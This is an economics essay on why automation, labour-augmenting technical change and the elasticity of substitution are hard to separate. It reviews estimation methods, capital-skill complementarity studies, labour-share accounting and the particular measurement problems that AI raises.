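The elasticity depends on how sharply the curve bends, which can't be determined from one point and its slope. A second point on the same curve would help, but technology changes from year to year, so next year's data give a point on a different curve. An economist can therefore draw this year's curve with any bend and then choose a technical change that makes next year's data fit too.

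For example, suppose that over a decade capital per worker rises by 10%, and wages rise by 12% relative to the price of capital. Output grows by 10% more than input growth can explain, and workers receive 60% of income. Each row of the table closely fits all of these facts.

| Elasticity between capital and labour | Growth in labour's efficiency | Growth in capital's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 5.2% |
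| 0.8 | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 1.6% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the extra capital would by itself have raised relative wages by 20%. They rose by only 12%, so technical change must have lowered them by 8% and was biased towards capital. If the elasticity is 2, the extra capital accounts for only 5 of the 12 points, so technical change must have added the other 7 and was biased towards labour. The observed facts are the same in both cases. All three rows use a CES function, which already assumes a constant elasticity, so that assumption doesn't solve the problem.

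### What gets around the theorem

The theorem applies when an economist assumes little about how technology changes and has data on only one economy. Stronger assumptions about technology, or data on more economies, can help separate automation from labour-augmenting progress.

*The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) compares the problem to estimating a demand curve. Prices and quantities alone don't show the slope of demand, because supply and demand may both have shifted. Economists need something that shifts supply but not demand. Similarly, they can estimate the elasticity of substitution if they find a change in wages or the price of capital that is unrelated to technology.

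Such changes are easier to find for individual plants than for a whole economy. Grossman and Oberfield describe work by Raval, who used changes in local amenities that affect how many people want to work in a place. Raval found elasticities of substitution between capital and labour of 0.3 to 0.5 within manufacturing plants. The figure for a whole economy can be quite different, because customers also switch between plants when costs change. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) combines both responses, and its estimates for American manufacturing as a whole mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.7.

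A similar opportunity might arise for the skill premium if a government opened many new universities for reasons unrelated to technology. Researchers could then estimate σ from the resulting fall in the premium, but they still could not separate automation from labour-augmenting progress. Given σ and relative supply, the standard equation yields only the total change in relative demand, which is the sum of the efficiency term and the task-share term. If σ is 1.4 and the total is zero, neither term may have changed, or graduates may have lost 4.2% of their tasks and become 10.5% more efficient, or they may have lost 8.4% and become 21% more efficient. The original theorem concerned separating the elasticity from one kind of technical change, whereas here there are two.

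The alternative is to make an assumption about technology. In a well-known case that Grossman and Oberfield discuss, Karabarbounis and Neiman compared long-run changes across countries in the price of investment goods and in capital's share of income. To get an elasticity from these data, they assumed either that progress was purely labour-augmenting or that it raised the efficiency of capital and labour equally. Both assumptions gave an elasticity above one. Glover and Short used similar techniques, but selected the data differently or adjusted for changes in real interest rates, and got slightly less than one. Grossman and Oberfield object that Karabarbounis and Neiman's assumptions rule out from the start many proposed explanations for the fall in the labour share, because those explanations involve neither kind of progress.

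### Assuming a smooth trend

The most common assumption, which Katz and Murphy made for the skill premium, is that the bias of technical change follows a smooth trend. Many others have assumed the same for capital and labour, and they typically find an elasticity below one. Grossman and Oberfield think this approach to the problem "simply assumes it away", since nobody can test an assumption about the bias without already knowing the elasticity.

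A trend may absorb most of the long-run movement in wages and inputs, leaving only short-run fluctuations from which to estimate the elasticity. Firms respond less to a temporary change in wages than to a permanent one, so the estimate may be too low.

A trend is a reasonable approximation when technology changes gradually, but it works much less well when automation arrives suddenly, as it may have with generative AI. Suppose σ is 1.4 and the relative supply of graduates grows by 2.8% a year, which lowers the premium by 2 log points a year. Graduates' relative efficiency grows by 7% a year, which raises it by 2 points, so the premium is constant. AI then begins to take over 1.4% of graduates' tasks each year, and the premium starts to fall by 1 point a year.

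A researcher who extends the old trend will find the premium falling 1 point a year faster than expected and may attribute this to automation, correctly in this case. But the premium would have fallen just as fast without automation if the growth of graduates' relative efficiency had slowed from 7% to 3.5% a year. And if AI had taken the same tasks while raising that growth from 7% to 10.5%, the premium would have stayed constant and the researcher would have found no sign of automation. The conclusion depends on the assumption that efficiency stayed on its trend, which is doubtful when a new technology both replaces graduates and helps them.

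A change in supply can also bias the estimate of σ. Suppose the relative supply of graduates begins to grow by 3.8% a year, one point faster than before, at the same time as AI arrives. The premium now falls by about 1.7 points a year, and the extra supply growth explains only 0.7 of that. Someone who keeps the trend fixed and attributes the whole fall to supply would estimate σ at about 0.6. Including data from before AI would move the estimate back towards 1.4 but would not eliminate the error.

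Katz and Murphy's trend of 3.3 log points a year also includes whatever automation took place between 1963 and 1987, along with new tasks and growth in relative efficiency. A steady fall in the number of tasks that low-skill workers do looks the same in their regression as steady skill-biased progress.

### Estimating everything together

León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, argue that economists have been too pessimistic about estimating the elasticity when technical change is biased. They also make assumptions about the path of technology, but they estimate three equations together: the production function, the condition that the wage equals what an extra unit of labour adds to output, and the same condition for the price of capital. The elasticity and the growth rates of efficiency appear in all three, so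 values that fit wages but not output will fit the system badly.

Single equations leave much more room for error. For example, suppose that an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 fits the history of income shares when effective capital per effective worker is rising. An elasticity of 2 fits equally well if that ratio was instead falling twice as fast. Data on output can help rule out one of these accounts.

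The second part of the method is normalisation, which means measuring everything relative to a base point, usually the average of the sample. The production function becomes

Y/Y0 = [π·(AK·K/K0)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−π)·(AL·L/L0)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where L now stands for all labour, AK and AL are the efficiencies of capital and labour (both equal to one at the base point), and a zero marks the base value of each quantity. The weight π is simply capital's share of income at the base point, so researchers can read it from the national accounts. Since K/K0 is the same in dollars as in thousands of dollars, normalisation also removes the problem with units that undermines the published figures from the Bloom model.

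León-Ledesma and colleagues tested the method on artificial economies whose true parameters they knew. Luoma and Luoto (2011) reuse the experiment and describe it step by step in *A Critique of the System Estimation Approach of Normalized CES Production Functions*.

1. Capital and labour grow for 50 years with random shocks. Labour grows by 1.5% a year on average.
2. The efficiency of each input grows at a constant rate, again with shocks. The two rates always add up to 2% a year, but the split between them varies.
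3. A CES function with a chosen elasticity gives output, the wage and the price of capital. Random errors then disturb the two prices.
4. Observed output is the sum of all payments to capital and labour, as in national accounts.
5. The researchers estimate the elasticity and the growth rates from these data, and compare them with the values they chose.

León-Ledesma and colleagues found that joint estimation recovers the true parameter values better than single equations do, especially with normalisation. In a later paper, *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation* (2012), León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman ran a similar experiment with 5,000 simulated histories for each case and true elasticities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. The estimates were very precise when they allowed for the right kind of technical progress, but when they imposed the wrong kind, the median estimate for a true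 elasticity of 0.5 could be as high as 1.07. The median estimate was 0.77 in one case where they assumed that capital and labour improved equally, although only capital had become more efficient.

Two features of the experiment make it easier than real research. First, computers estimate such systems by starting from a guess and improving it, and in the 2012 simulations the starting guess was the true answer. Second, efficiency in the artificial economies always grows along a constant trend with temporary shocks, and never goes through a lasting change like the arrival of a new kind of automation. Success in the experiment is therefore weak evidence that the method would work after 2022.

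Luoma and Luoto add the statistical objection that the usual estimator pulls the estimated elasticity towards one. It treats output as independent of errors in the wage, but observed output is the sum of payments to capital and labour, so an error in the wage also affects output. In their simulations with a true elasticity of 0.5, ignoring this connection gave an average estimate of 0.55 to 0.57, while their own method, which accounts for it, gave almost exactly 0.5.

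A problem remains when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is close to one. At exactly one, the efficiencies of capital and labour have no separate effects on the data, so they cannot be estimated separately. The estimates become imprecise well before that point. In one set of simulations where capital's efficiency did not grow, the standard error of its estimated growth rate was 0.1 percentage points a year when the true elasticity was 0.5, and 1.5 points when it was 0.9. Total progress was only 2 points a year, so the second estimate is nearly useless for telling one kind of progress from another.

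### The Canadian test

The method gives sensible results on American data for 1952 to 2009. León-Ledesma and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the statistical technique. They estimate that labour's efficiency grows by about 2% a year and capital's, in most cases, by 0.4%.

Stewart and Li tried the same approach on Canada's business sector from 1961 to 2012. They expected the data to suit it unusually well because Statistics Canada had produced all of it consistently, whereas earlier researchers had to assemble their own series for the United States and the euro area. They also let the growth rate of each efficiency vary smoothly over time. To check their code, they first reproduced the earlier American results.

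The Canadian results were much less clear. Researchers look for the parameter values that make the observed data most likely, and Stewart and Li found four separate peaks in this likelihood, at elasticities of 0.919, 1.033, 1.179 and 2.215. The last peak was the highest, but the others were almost as high. All four implied productivity growth of about 1% a year, but they differed greatly in how much of that growth came from labour and how much from capital, which the method is meant to determine.

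Small changes to the method also moved the best answer a long way.

| Version of the model | Best-fitting elasticity | Range of all the peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.215 | 0.919 to 2.215 |
| Capital's weight fixed at its observed value, 0.377 | 1.033 | 0.632 to 1.744 |
| Simpler approximation of the production function | 1.187 | 1.033 to 1.797 |

The change in the second row should have made almost no difference, because the full model's estimate of capital's weight was already close to 0.377. Yet it cut the best-fitting elasticity by more than half. Stewart and Li then imposed economically meaningful restrictions. Only one restricted model both passed their statistical tests and had a plausible elasticity, about 1.03. In that model, labour's efficiency grows at a constant rate, but the estimated rate was negative and not significantly different from zero.

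The problem is partly mathematical, because the formula breaks down at an elasticity of exactly one, which creates peaks nearby. Stewart and Li strongly reject one as the true value, so they can't settle on it. They also suggest that imported materials, which the model does not treat separately, may matter more in Canada than in the United States. The method may therefore work for some countries and periods, but a researcher can't know this in advance. A single estimate doesn't show whether others fit equally well, so it is worth asking anyone who reports one to show the other peaks too.

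*Normalizing VES production functions* (Del Río and Rebelo, 2026) extends normalisation to production functions in which the elasticity of substitution can vary. This removes one restrictive assumption, but the aim is still to estimate how fast each input's efficiency grows.

The normalised system holds the weights in the production function fixed, but automation changes them as capital takes over tasks. Suppose the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.5, within the range of the American estimates, and automation lowers labour's weight from 0.60 to 0.57 while raising capital's from 0.40 to 0.43. This is mathematically equivalent to keeping the old weights, raising labour's efficiency by about 5% and lowering capital's by about 7%. If the change happened gradually, a researcher using the method would report it as labour-augmenting progress.

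## Do data on machines and software separate them?

If a researcher knows how much equipment firms use and how easily it replaces each group of workers, they can calculate the equipment's effect on the skill premium and subtract it from the total change. The supply of graduates accounts for another part of the change, and the researcher assigns the remainder to worker efficiency. This method replaces at least part of Katz and Murphy's time trend with recorded data on spending and prices.

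The approach builds on capital-skill complementarity, the hypothesis Griliches proposed in 1969 that equipment replaces low-skill workers more easily than high-skill workers. If so, cheaper machines raise the relative demand for graduates even if nobody gets better at their job.

### Replacing the trend with equipment

Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality*, turned the hypothesis into a production function with two kinds of workers and two kinds of capital, structures such as buildings (Ks) and equipment (Ke):

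Y = A·Ks^α · [μ·(AL·L)^γ + (1−μ)·(λ·Ke^φ + (1−λ)·(AH·H)^φ)^(γ/φ)]^((1−α)/γ)

A is productivity common to all inputs, and μ and λ are weights. The inner bracket bundles equipment with high-skill workers, and the outer bracket combines this bundle with low-skill workers. As in the Bloom model, φ determines how easily capital replaces high-skill workers, and γ determines how easily the low-skill side of the economy replaces the high-skill side.

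If wages are competitive, the premium changes by

d ln(wH/wL) = −(1−γ) d ln(H/L) + γ d ln(AH/AL) + (γ−φ)·s·[d ln Ke − d ln(AH·H)]

where s is equipment's share of the income that the bundle earns. The first two terms are the standard equation again, because 1−γ equals 1/σ. The third term is new. If γ is greater than φ, the premium rises whenever equipment grows faster than the effective supply of high-skill workers. This is the Bloom model's condition for AI to narrow the premium, with the inequality reversed.

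The equipment stock is hard to measure because quality changes. A thousand dollars bought far more computing power in 1990 than in 1970, and official price indices capture only part of the improvement. Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, divide each year's spending by a quality-adjusted price to get real investment, then add it to the previous year's stock, less depreciation. The quality-adjusted price of equipment relative to other goods fell by 4.3% a year between 1963 and 1992, and by about 6.6% a year after that. By 2019 the stock of equipment was more than eighty times its 1963 level, while the stock of structures was 4.7 times as large.

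Krusell and colleagues chose their parameters to match the labour share, the ratio of high-skill to low-skill workers' total pay, and the condition that equipment and structures earn the same expected return. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1.67 between equipment and low-skill workers, and 0.67 between equipment and high-skill workers. With these values, they found that changes in observed inputs alone account for most of the variation in the US premium over 30 years. This is less of an independent test than it may seem, because the ratio of total pay is the premium multiplied by relative hours of work, so a model that fits the ratio will also fit the premium.

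The results held up well when economists added newer data. Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2020), in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality*, extended the sample to 2017 and estimated elasticities of about 1.71 and 0.76. The same production function fitted both the original period, when the premium fell and then rose, and the later years, when it rose steadily. Ohanian and colleagues also estimated 0.76 for equipment and high-skill workers, using data to 2019.

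However, a model that fits the premium can still fit other data poorly. Ohanian and colleagues' model overpredicts the labour share by 2 to 4 percentage points at the end of their sample. They also point out that Maliar and colleagues' estimates imply returns on capital of around 35–40% a year, which is far too high.

The forecasts have done worse. Maliar and colleagues projected that the premium would keep rising until 2037, though more slowly, but it has fallen since 2022. *Technology Adoption and the Slowdown in Skilled Labor Demand* (Baksy, 2024) notes that growth in the premium had already slowed after 2000 while capital prices kept falling steadily, which these models did not predict. Baksy attributes the slowdown to graduates becoming expensive, which led firms to adopt technologies that needed fewer of them. If that is right, elasticities estimated from older equipment may not apply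 to newer equipment.

### Two readings of the same data

McAdam and Willman (2015), in *Unraveling the skill premium*, tested complementarity against the alternative that high-skill workers became more efficient. They used American data for 1963 to 2008 and the normalised system approach they had developed with León-Ledesma. Their five equations cover output, both wages and the costs of both kinds of capital, and each of the four inputs has its own rate of efficiency growth. Both explanations are special cases of this framework.

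A suitably restricted production function could reproduce capital-skill complementarity, but other versions fitted better. In the best ones, high-skill and low-skill workers are grouped together, separately from equipment, so equipment favours neither group. The skill premium then rises only because high-skill workers' efficiency grows much faster than low-skill workers'.

This counts against the equipment explanation, but not decisively. The competing versions arrange the inputs differently, and none is a special case of another, so McAdam and Willman could not use the usual tests, which drop one term and measure how much the fit worsens. They describe an "apparent observational equivalence" between the two explanations.

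A rough calculation shows why the two are hard to tell apart. In McAdam and Willman's data, the premium rose by about 0.6 log points a year, while the supply of high-skill relative to low-skill labour grew by 2.9% a year. With an elasticity of 1.67, this growth in supply would have lowered the premium by about 1.8 points a year, so something else must have raised it by 2.4 points a year. The table divides those 2.4 points between equipment and worker efficiency, assuming that equipment earns 47% of the bundle's income.

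| Growth in equipment per year | Strength of complementarity | Due to equipment | Left for worker efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | As Krusell and colleagues estimated | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 4.5% | As Krusell and colleagues estimated | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 8.1% | A quarter as strong | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Both growth rates come from published data on American equipment. The higher is the average in Maliar and colleagues' series for 1963 to 2017, and the lower is the average in McAdam and Willman's. The periods differ by nine years, but most of the gap must come from how the researchers measured equipment. Changing either the series or the assumed strength of complementarity is enough to turn equipment from the main cause of the rising premium into a minor one. Equipment per graduate and graduates' relative efficiency could also both have risen fairly steadily for decades, which makes their effects harder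 to separate.

*Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality* (Violante 2022) defends the equipment explanation, which Violante helped develop. Acemoglu objected in 2002 that the price of equipment no longer helps explain the premium once a regression includes a time trend. Violante replies that the model doesn't imply that regression, and that the price would look insignificant in it even if the model were true.

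Violante's own regression includes both the complementarity term and a trend. The estimated trend is 2.0 log points a year with a standard error of 3.6, so it is not significantly different from zero or from Katz and Murphy's trend of 3.3 points. The regression therefore doesn't show that equipment can replace the trend.

### Shipping costs and French firms

More years of national data are unlikely to settle this. Researchers need a price change unrelated to technology, as they do for the elasticity between capital and labour. *Capital-skill complementarity in firms and in the aggregate economy* (Berlingieri, Boeri and colleagues, 2024) uses changes in the cost of shipping machines to France.

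If one French manufacturer buys heavy machines from a distant country and a competitor buys similar machines from nearby, a rise in oil and jet fuel prices increases the first firm's equipment costs by more. Any difference in how the two firms then change their mix of workers shows how equipment prices affect the demand for skill. Berlingieri and colleagues use fuel prices, distances and the usual mode of transport for each product to predict the change in each firm's shipping costs. They weight these changes by what the firm imported five years earlier, so that its response to the new prices can't affect the measure.

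They need similar outside changes for wages and sales. For wages, they use the national growth of other industries. When an industry that employs many high-skill workers expands, it raises high-skill pay in the regions where it is concentrated, including at firms in other industries. For sales, they use changes in world exports of the intermediate goods each firm buys, because cheaper supplies lower its costs and help it sell more.

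This design compares firms in the same sector and year, so any trend they share in the relative efficiency of high-skill workers cancels out. Individual firms can also have their own trends, as long as these are unrelated to their exposure to the outside changes. That assumption could fail, for example if firms that import from far away were also reorganising their work faster. But it is much weaker than assuming that efficiency has no trend, which is how Krusell and colleagues identified their elasticities.

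The data cover 1997 to 2007 and combine tax, employment and customs records. The tax records include only 24% of French firms, but these produce 94% of gross output. The employment records give occupations but not education, so Berlingieri and colleagues count managers, professionals and "qualified workers" as high-skill, and clerks and blue-collar workers as low-skill. Their skill premium is therefore not exactly a college premium.

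They also chose a more flexible production function, in which each input has its own substitution parameter. In the function that Krusell and colleagues used, cheaper equipment always raises low-skill workers' real wages, even if it raises high-skill wages more. That rules out the wage losses that automation can cause, yet real wages fell for American workers with little education in the 1980s. In the more flexible function, cheaper equipment can lower low-skill wages if complementarity is strong enough.

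The estimated parameters are 1.28 for low-skill workers, 1.11 for high-skill workers and 1.20 for equipment. Because the low-skill parameter is larger than the high-skill one, equipment replaces low-skill workers slightly more easily than high-skill workers. When Berlingieri and colleagues repeated the estimation on 200 resampled versions of the data, the high-skill parameter was the larger of the two in 6% of them.

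### From the firm to the economy

Berlingieri and colleagues measure complementarity in the whole economy because cheaper equipment also changes which firms grow. Their measure is the elasticity between equipment and low-skill workers minus the elasticity between equipment and high-skill workers, and they divide it into three parts.

- Within each firm, equipment replaces low-skill workers more easily. This contributes 0.17.
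- Firms that use a lot of equipment replace the most labour when its price falls. They also employ relatively many high-skill workers, so this effect reduces the demand for skill and contributes −0.10.
- The same firms see their costs fall the most, so they can cut prices and take customers from others. As they expand, they hire more high-skill workers, which contributes 0.14.

The size of the last effect depends on how readily customers switch. Berlingieri and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 4.5 between firms in the same industry and 3.1 between industries, using exchange-rate changes that made some firms' imports cheaper than others'.

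The three parts add up to 0.20. The same measure calculated from Krusell and colleagues' American estimates is 2.39, about twelve times as large. A 1% fall in the price of equipment raises the French skill premium by 0.06%, compared with 0.39% in the American estimates.

To check whether France simply differs from the United States, Berlingieri and colleagues applied the older method to national French data for the same years and got 0.37%. They conclude that the older method overstates complementarity because it rules out a trend in relative efficiency. Without that trend, any rise in the demand for skill that the equipment series can't otherwise explain inflates the estimated effect of equipment.

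Between 1997 and 2007, the price of equipment fell by 58 log points relative to the low-skill wage, about half because equipment became cheaper and half because wages rose. Berlingieri and colleagues estimate that this raised the skill premium by 3.3 log points. With the older method's elasticity, the same fall would have raised it by about 21. Over the same period, the relative supply of high-skill workers rose substantially, which on its own would have lowered the premium by almost 21 log points. Yet the premium rose slightly. The fall in the relative price of equipment offset only part of the effect of supply, so something else must have increased the demand for skill. Berlingieri and colleagues assign a substantial role to skill-augmenting technical change that is not built into equipment.

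The evidence that equipment is only part of the explanation is stronger than the evidence for its exact contribution. The 90% confidence interval for that contribution runs from 1.6 to 4.8 log points, and letting equipment prices fall by different amounts at different firms raises the central estimate to 4.1. These figures are all far below 21. When Berlingieri and colleagues used the older production function at the firm level, the estimated elasticity was still 0.06, but its interval included zero. Direct comparisons in a revised version of the paper also showed that firms whose equipment became cheaper for outside reasons increased their relative demand for skilled workers. However, the paper cites a study by Aghion and others in which equipment favours neither group, and one by Curtis and others in which it favours low-skill workers.

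The remainder is harder to interpret. Berlingieri and colleagues attribute it to all remaining shocks, of which skill-augmenting progress is only one. Their measure of imported equipment covers capital goods and parts, so software that a firm downloads or rents would probably end up in the remainder too, even if it automates work. Another study of French firms, *Techies, Trade, and Skill-Biased Productivity*, measures technology by the number of "techies", meaning staff who work on information technology or research and development. It finds that employing them raises a firm's measured skill-biased productivity. Some of the apparent gain in workers' efficiency may therefore come from technology that the capital data omit.

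### What the method needs for AI

To apply this method to AI, researchers need to separate AI from other capital and estimate its stock, its quality-adjusted price and the elasticity of substitution between AI and high-skill workers. Taniguchi and Yamada (2022), in *ICT Capital–Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality*, did this for information and communication technology in 14 OECD countries between 1970 and 2005. Even allowing for unobserved changes in efficiency, they found that observed capital and labour explained most of the change in the premium in the majority of countries.

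Separation is even more important for AI, because AI may move the premium in the opposite direction from other equipment. Ohanian and colleagues count intellectual property products, which include software, as equipment. If AI investment goes into the same category, then under their elasticities it raises the premium. If AI instead replaces graduates and the premium falls, a researcher will find a large gap between the predicted and actual premium, and may conclude that graduates have become less efficient relative to other workers.

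The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a question less than 18 months later. Equipment prices fell by only 6.6% a year, and that was enough to make economists disagree about how much equipment there was.

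If a firm spends $1 million a year on AI and we divide that spending by a price that falls 13-fold annually, the firm buys 1 unit in the first year, 13 in the second and 169 in the third. The third year's purchases make up 92% of the total, even before depreciation. The estimated stock therefore depends almost entirely on the latest price, and an error in the rate of decline compounds every year.

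There are good reasons to doubt that 13-fold is the right rate for this purpose. It describes the falling cost of a fixed benchmark score, but many firms pay for better models instead, and a thirteenfold fall in the cost of answering exam questions doesn't mean that a law firm gets thirteen times as much useful work for its money. The usual method of estimating a capital stock also fixes a machine's quality when a firm buys it, but an old chip can run a new, better model. Most firms rent AI by subscription or by use, so it may appear in their accounts as a service and not as capital.

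Errors in measuring the AI stock then become errors in estimated worker efficiency. In the Bloom model without robots, if AI earns 5% of the income in the high-skill nest and its effective stock triples in a year, the premium falls by 1.2 log points. A researcher who uses the 13-fold figure will expect a fall of 4.1 points and will attribute the 2.9-point gap to graduates becoming about 8% more efficient, although no worker's efficiency changed. If the stock instead grew 13-fold and the researcher assumed that it tripled, graduates would wrongly appear to have become less efficient.

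The 5% share and the elasticities could also be wrong. Researchers cannot use shipping costs to estimate the elasticity between AI and graduates, because a model reaches every customer over the internet at much the same price. A gradual rollout would be more useful. Violante cites a study by Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, who used the staggered arrival of broadband across regions and found that it complemented skilled workers. AI has spread with far less delay between places, but some employers have banned or restricted it for reasons unrelated to their workers' skills, such as data protection rules. Researchers could compare these employers with similar ones that have not.

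Even a good estimate of the elasticity might not stay valid for long. Berlingieri and colleagues measured responses over five-year periods, which is reasonable for factory machinery. But a language model that helps a lawyer check a contract this year may write the whole contract next year, so the elasticity could change before researchers have enough data to estimate it.

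## Do the labour share and productivity growth reveal automation?

Automation and gains in worker efficiency can have the same effect on relative pay, but they affect the labour share and total factor productivity (TFP) differently. When capital takes over a task, the income from that task goes to the owners of the capital, so the labour share falls. When workers become more efficient, they keep their tasks, and the labour share changes only through substitution between labour and capital. Worker efficiency raises TFP in proportion to the efficiency gain, so if workers receive 60% of output and become 10% more efficient, TFP rises by about 6%. Automation raises TFP only by the cost it saves, so if machines take over tasks worth 3% of output and do them 30% more cheaply, TFP rises by about 0.9%.

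This helps distinguish cases that look identical in wage data. Suppose again that σ, the elasticity between the two skill groups, is 1.4. Suppose also that workers receive 60% of output, graduates receive 54% of all wages, and the tasks AI takes over cost 30% less when AI does them.

| What happens | Skill premium | Labour share | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital takes over 4.2% of graduates' tasks | −3% | −1.4 points | +0.4% |
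| Other workers become 10.5% more efficient | −3% | No change | +2.9% |
| Capital takes over 4.2% of graduates' tasks, and graduates become 10.5% more efficient | No change | −1.4 points | +3.8% |
| Nothing | No change | No change | No change |

The labour share falls only if graduates lose work to AI, and it falls even if rising efficiency fully offsets the effect of automation on the wage premium.

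The calculation uses the model in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, in which firms can buy as much capital as they want at a fixed price. In its online appendix, Acemoglu and Restrepo show that standardisation also leaves the labour share unchanged, because tasks move between groups of workers. So if chatbots let paralegals do lawyers' work, the premium should fall while the labour share stays the same.

If the capital stock is fixed instead, workers' efficiency does affect the labour share, but not by much. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 between capital and labour, making all workers 10% more efficient lowers the labour share, as automation does, but only from 60% to about 59.4%. To lower it to 57% through efficiency alone, workers would have to become about 64% more efficient, which would raise TFP by about 34%.

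A fall of 1.4 points in the labour share is large by historical standards. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which uses changes in the labour share to size its automation scenarios, equates a one-point fall with five to ten years of past change. If AI cut the skill premium by 3% through automation, the fall in the labour share should therefore be visible, unless something else moved the share at the same time.

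### Accounting for the wage bill

Acemoglu and Restrepo turned this idea into an accounting method in *Automation and New Tasks*. They start with the wage bill per person, which is the total amount employers pay for labour divided by the population. It equals output per person times the labour share. The overall labour share depends on each industry's share of output and on the labour share within each industry. They split growth in the wage bill per person into four parts.

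1. The productivity effect is the growth of output per person. If nothing else changed, the wage bill would grow at this rate.
2. The composition effect is the change that comes from some industries growing faster than others. The wage bill rises if output moves towards industries with high labour shares.
3. The substitution effect is the change in each industry's labour share that comes from wages rising or falling relative to the cost of capital, after adjusting both for efficiency.
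4. The change in task content is whatever remains of the change in each industry's labour share. A fall means that capital has taken over tasks, and a rise means that workers have gained new ones.

For one industry, the last step is

change in task content = d ln s − (1−η)(1−s) · [d ln(W/R) − d ln(AL/AK)]

where s is the industry's labour share, η is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and W and R are the wage and the cost of using capital. AL and AK are the efficiencies of labour and capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo set η at 0.8, following a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval. They assume that AL/AK grew as fast as labour productivity, at 2% a year until 1987 and 1.46% a year afterwards.

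Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60% to 57% (5.1 log points) over five years, while wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital. The assumed growth in AL/AK accounts for 7.3 of those 10 points. Multiplying the remaining 2.7 by 0.2 and by 0.4 gives a substitution effect of 0.2 points. This effect raises the labour share, so the change in task content lowered it by 5.3 points. The method attributes the fall in the labour share to automation.

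To separate automation from new tasks, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that an industry either automates or introduces new tasks in any five-year period, but not both. They average each industry's change in task content over five years and count falls as displacement and rises as "reinstatement", in which new tasks bring workers back into production. The table gives their results for the United States in per cent a year.

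| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the four decades before 1987, automation and new tasks almost exactly offset each other, so neither was easy to see in the overall labour share. After 1987, automation displaced labour faster and new tasks reinstated it more slowly. Together, these changes cumulatively reduced the demand for labour by about 10%. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30%.

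The composition effect was small in both periods, but it has sometimes been larger. Between 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in American agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Yet total demand for labour rose, partly because output moved into industry, where the labour share was much higher. Someone who looked only at the national labour share could easily have missed the mechanisation of farming.

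Task content is a residual, so it includes anything the other three effects leave out. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked it against direct measures of automation, such as robots and routine jobs, and of new tasks, such as new job titles. All the correlations had the expected sign, but no single measure explained more than 18% of the variation between industries. The correlations support their interpretation but don't rule out a large role for other causes.

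They also tested the opposite explanation, that task content never changes and efficiency growth accounts for every movement in industry labour shares. This would have required TFP growth several times what the United States had experienced in seven decades. The result depends on η, because efficiency affects the labour share less as η approaches one. If η were 0.5, which is at the low end of Oberfield and Raval's later estimates for manufacturing, the required growth would be about 60% lower.

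AI creates two further problems for the method. An industry may well automate tasks and create new ones within the same five years, for example if a law firm automates drafting and hires people to check the drafts. The method then records only the net change, so it understates both effects.

Many firms also rent AI instead of owning it. Suppose a law firm with value added of $100 million pays $60 million in wages, and AI then does work that used to cost $5 million in wages. If the firm owns the AI, its labour share falls to 55%. If it rents the AI for $3.5 million a year, the rent counts as a purchase from another firm, value added falls to $96.5 million, and the labour share falls only to 57%. The rest of the change appears as a composition effect, because income moves to an AI company that probably has a low labour share, so some automation of legal work would not count as displacement.

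### Testing an explanation against productivity growth

TFP provides a separate check, which Acemoglu and Restrepo applied to the college premium in *Unpacking Skill Bias*. With Katz and Murphy's elasticity of 1.4 and no automation, graduates' efficiency would have had to grow by 11.3% a year between 1963 and 1987 to explain the premium, even if other workers' efficiency did not grow at all.

Such rapid growth should have been obvious in the productivity data. College workers received about a quarter of all wages in 1963, and wages were about two-thirds of output, so they received about 17% of output. Multiplying that share by the 11.3% growth rate gives TFP growth of at least 1.9% a year, but actual TFP growth was 1.2%. Using college workers' average share over the period raises the minimum to about 2.8%.

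The same explanation also doesn't fit the wages of other workers. More efficient graduates make everyone else's work more valuable, so, according to the online appendix, the real wages of workers without a college education should have grown by about 2% a year. But the real wages of men without any college education have fallen by about 0.2% a year since 1970.

Automation doesn't have this problem, because it can change relative pay a lot while saving little money. If machines did low-skill workers' tasks 30% more cheaply, which is Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure for industrial robots, automation could explain the rise in demand for graduates with TFP growth of only 0.54% a year.

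However, the test is much weaker if σ is higher. With Acemoglu and Autor's estimate of 1.63, the minimum for 1963–1992 is 1.2% a year, barely above the actual 1.1%. The next table extends the calculation to the values of σ in the more recent meta-analysis, using Katz and Murphy's figure of 4.5% a year for growth in the relative supply of college workers.

| σ | Required growth in graduates' efficiency | Minimum TFP growth, 1963 share | TFP growth, average share |
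|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 11.3% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

At an elasticity of 2, efficiency alone could explain the premium without exceeding actual TFP growth, although it would leave little room for any other kind of progress. An elasticity of 4 would leave plenty. Since the meta-analysis gives 2 as its lower bound, the TFP test shows only that either automation mattered or the elasticity is higher than Katz and Murphy thought, not that automation drove the premium.

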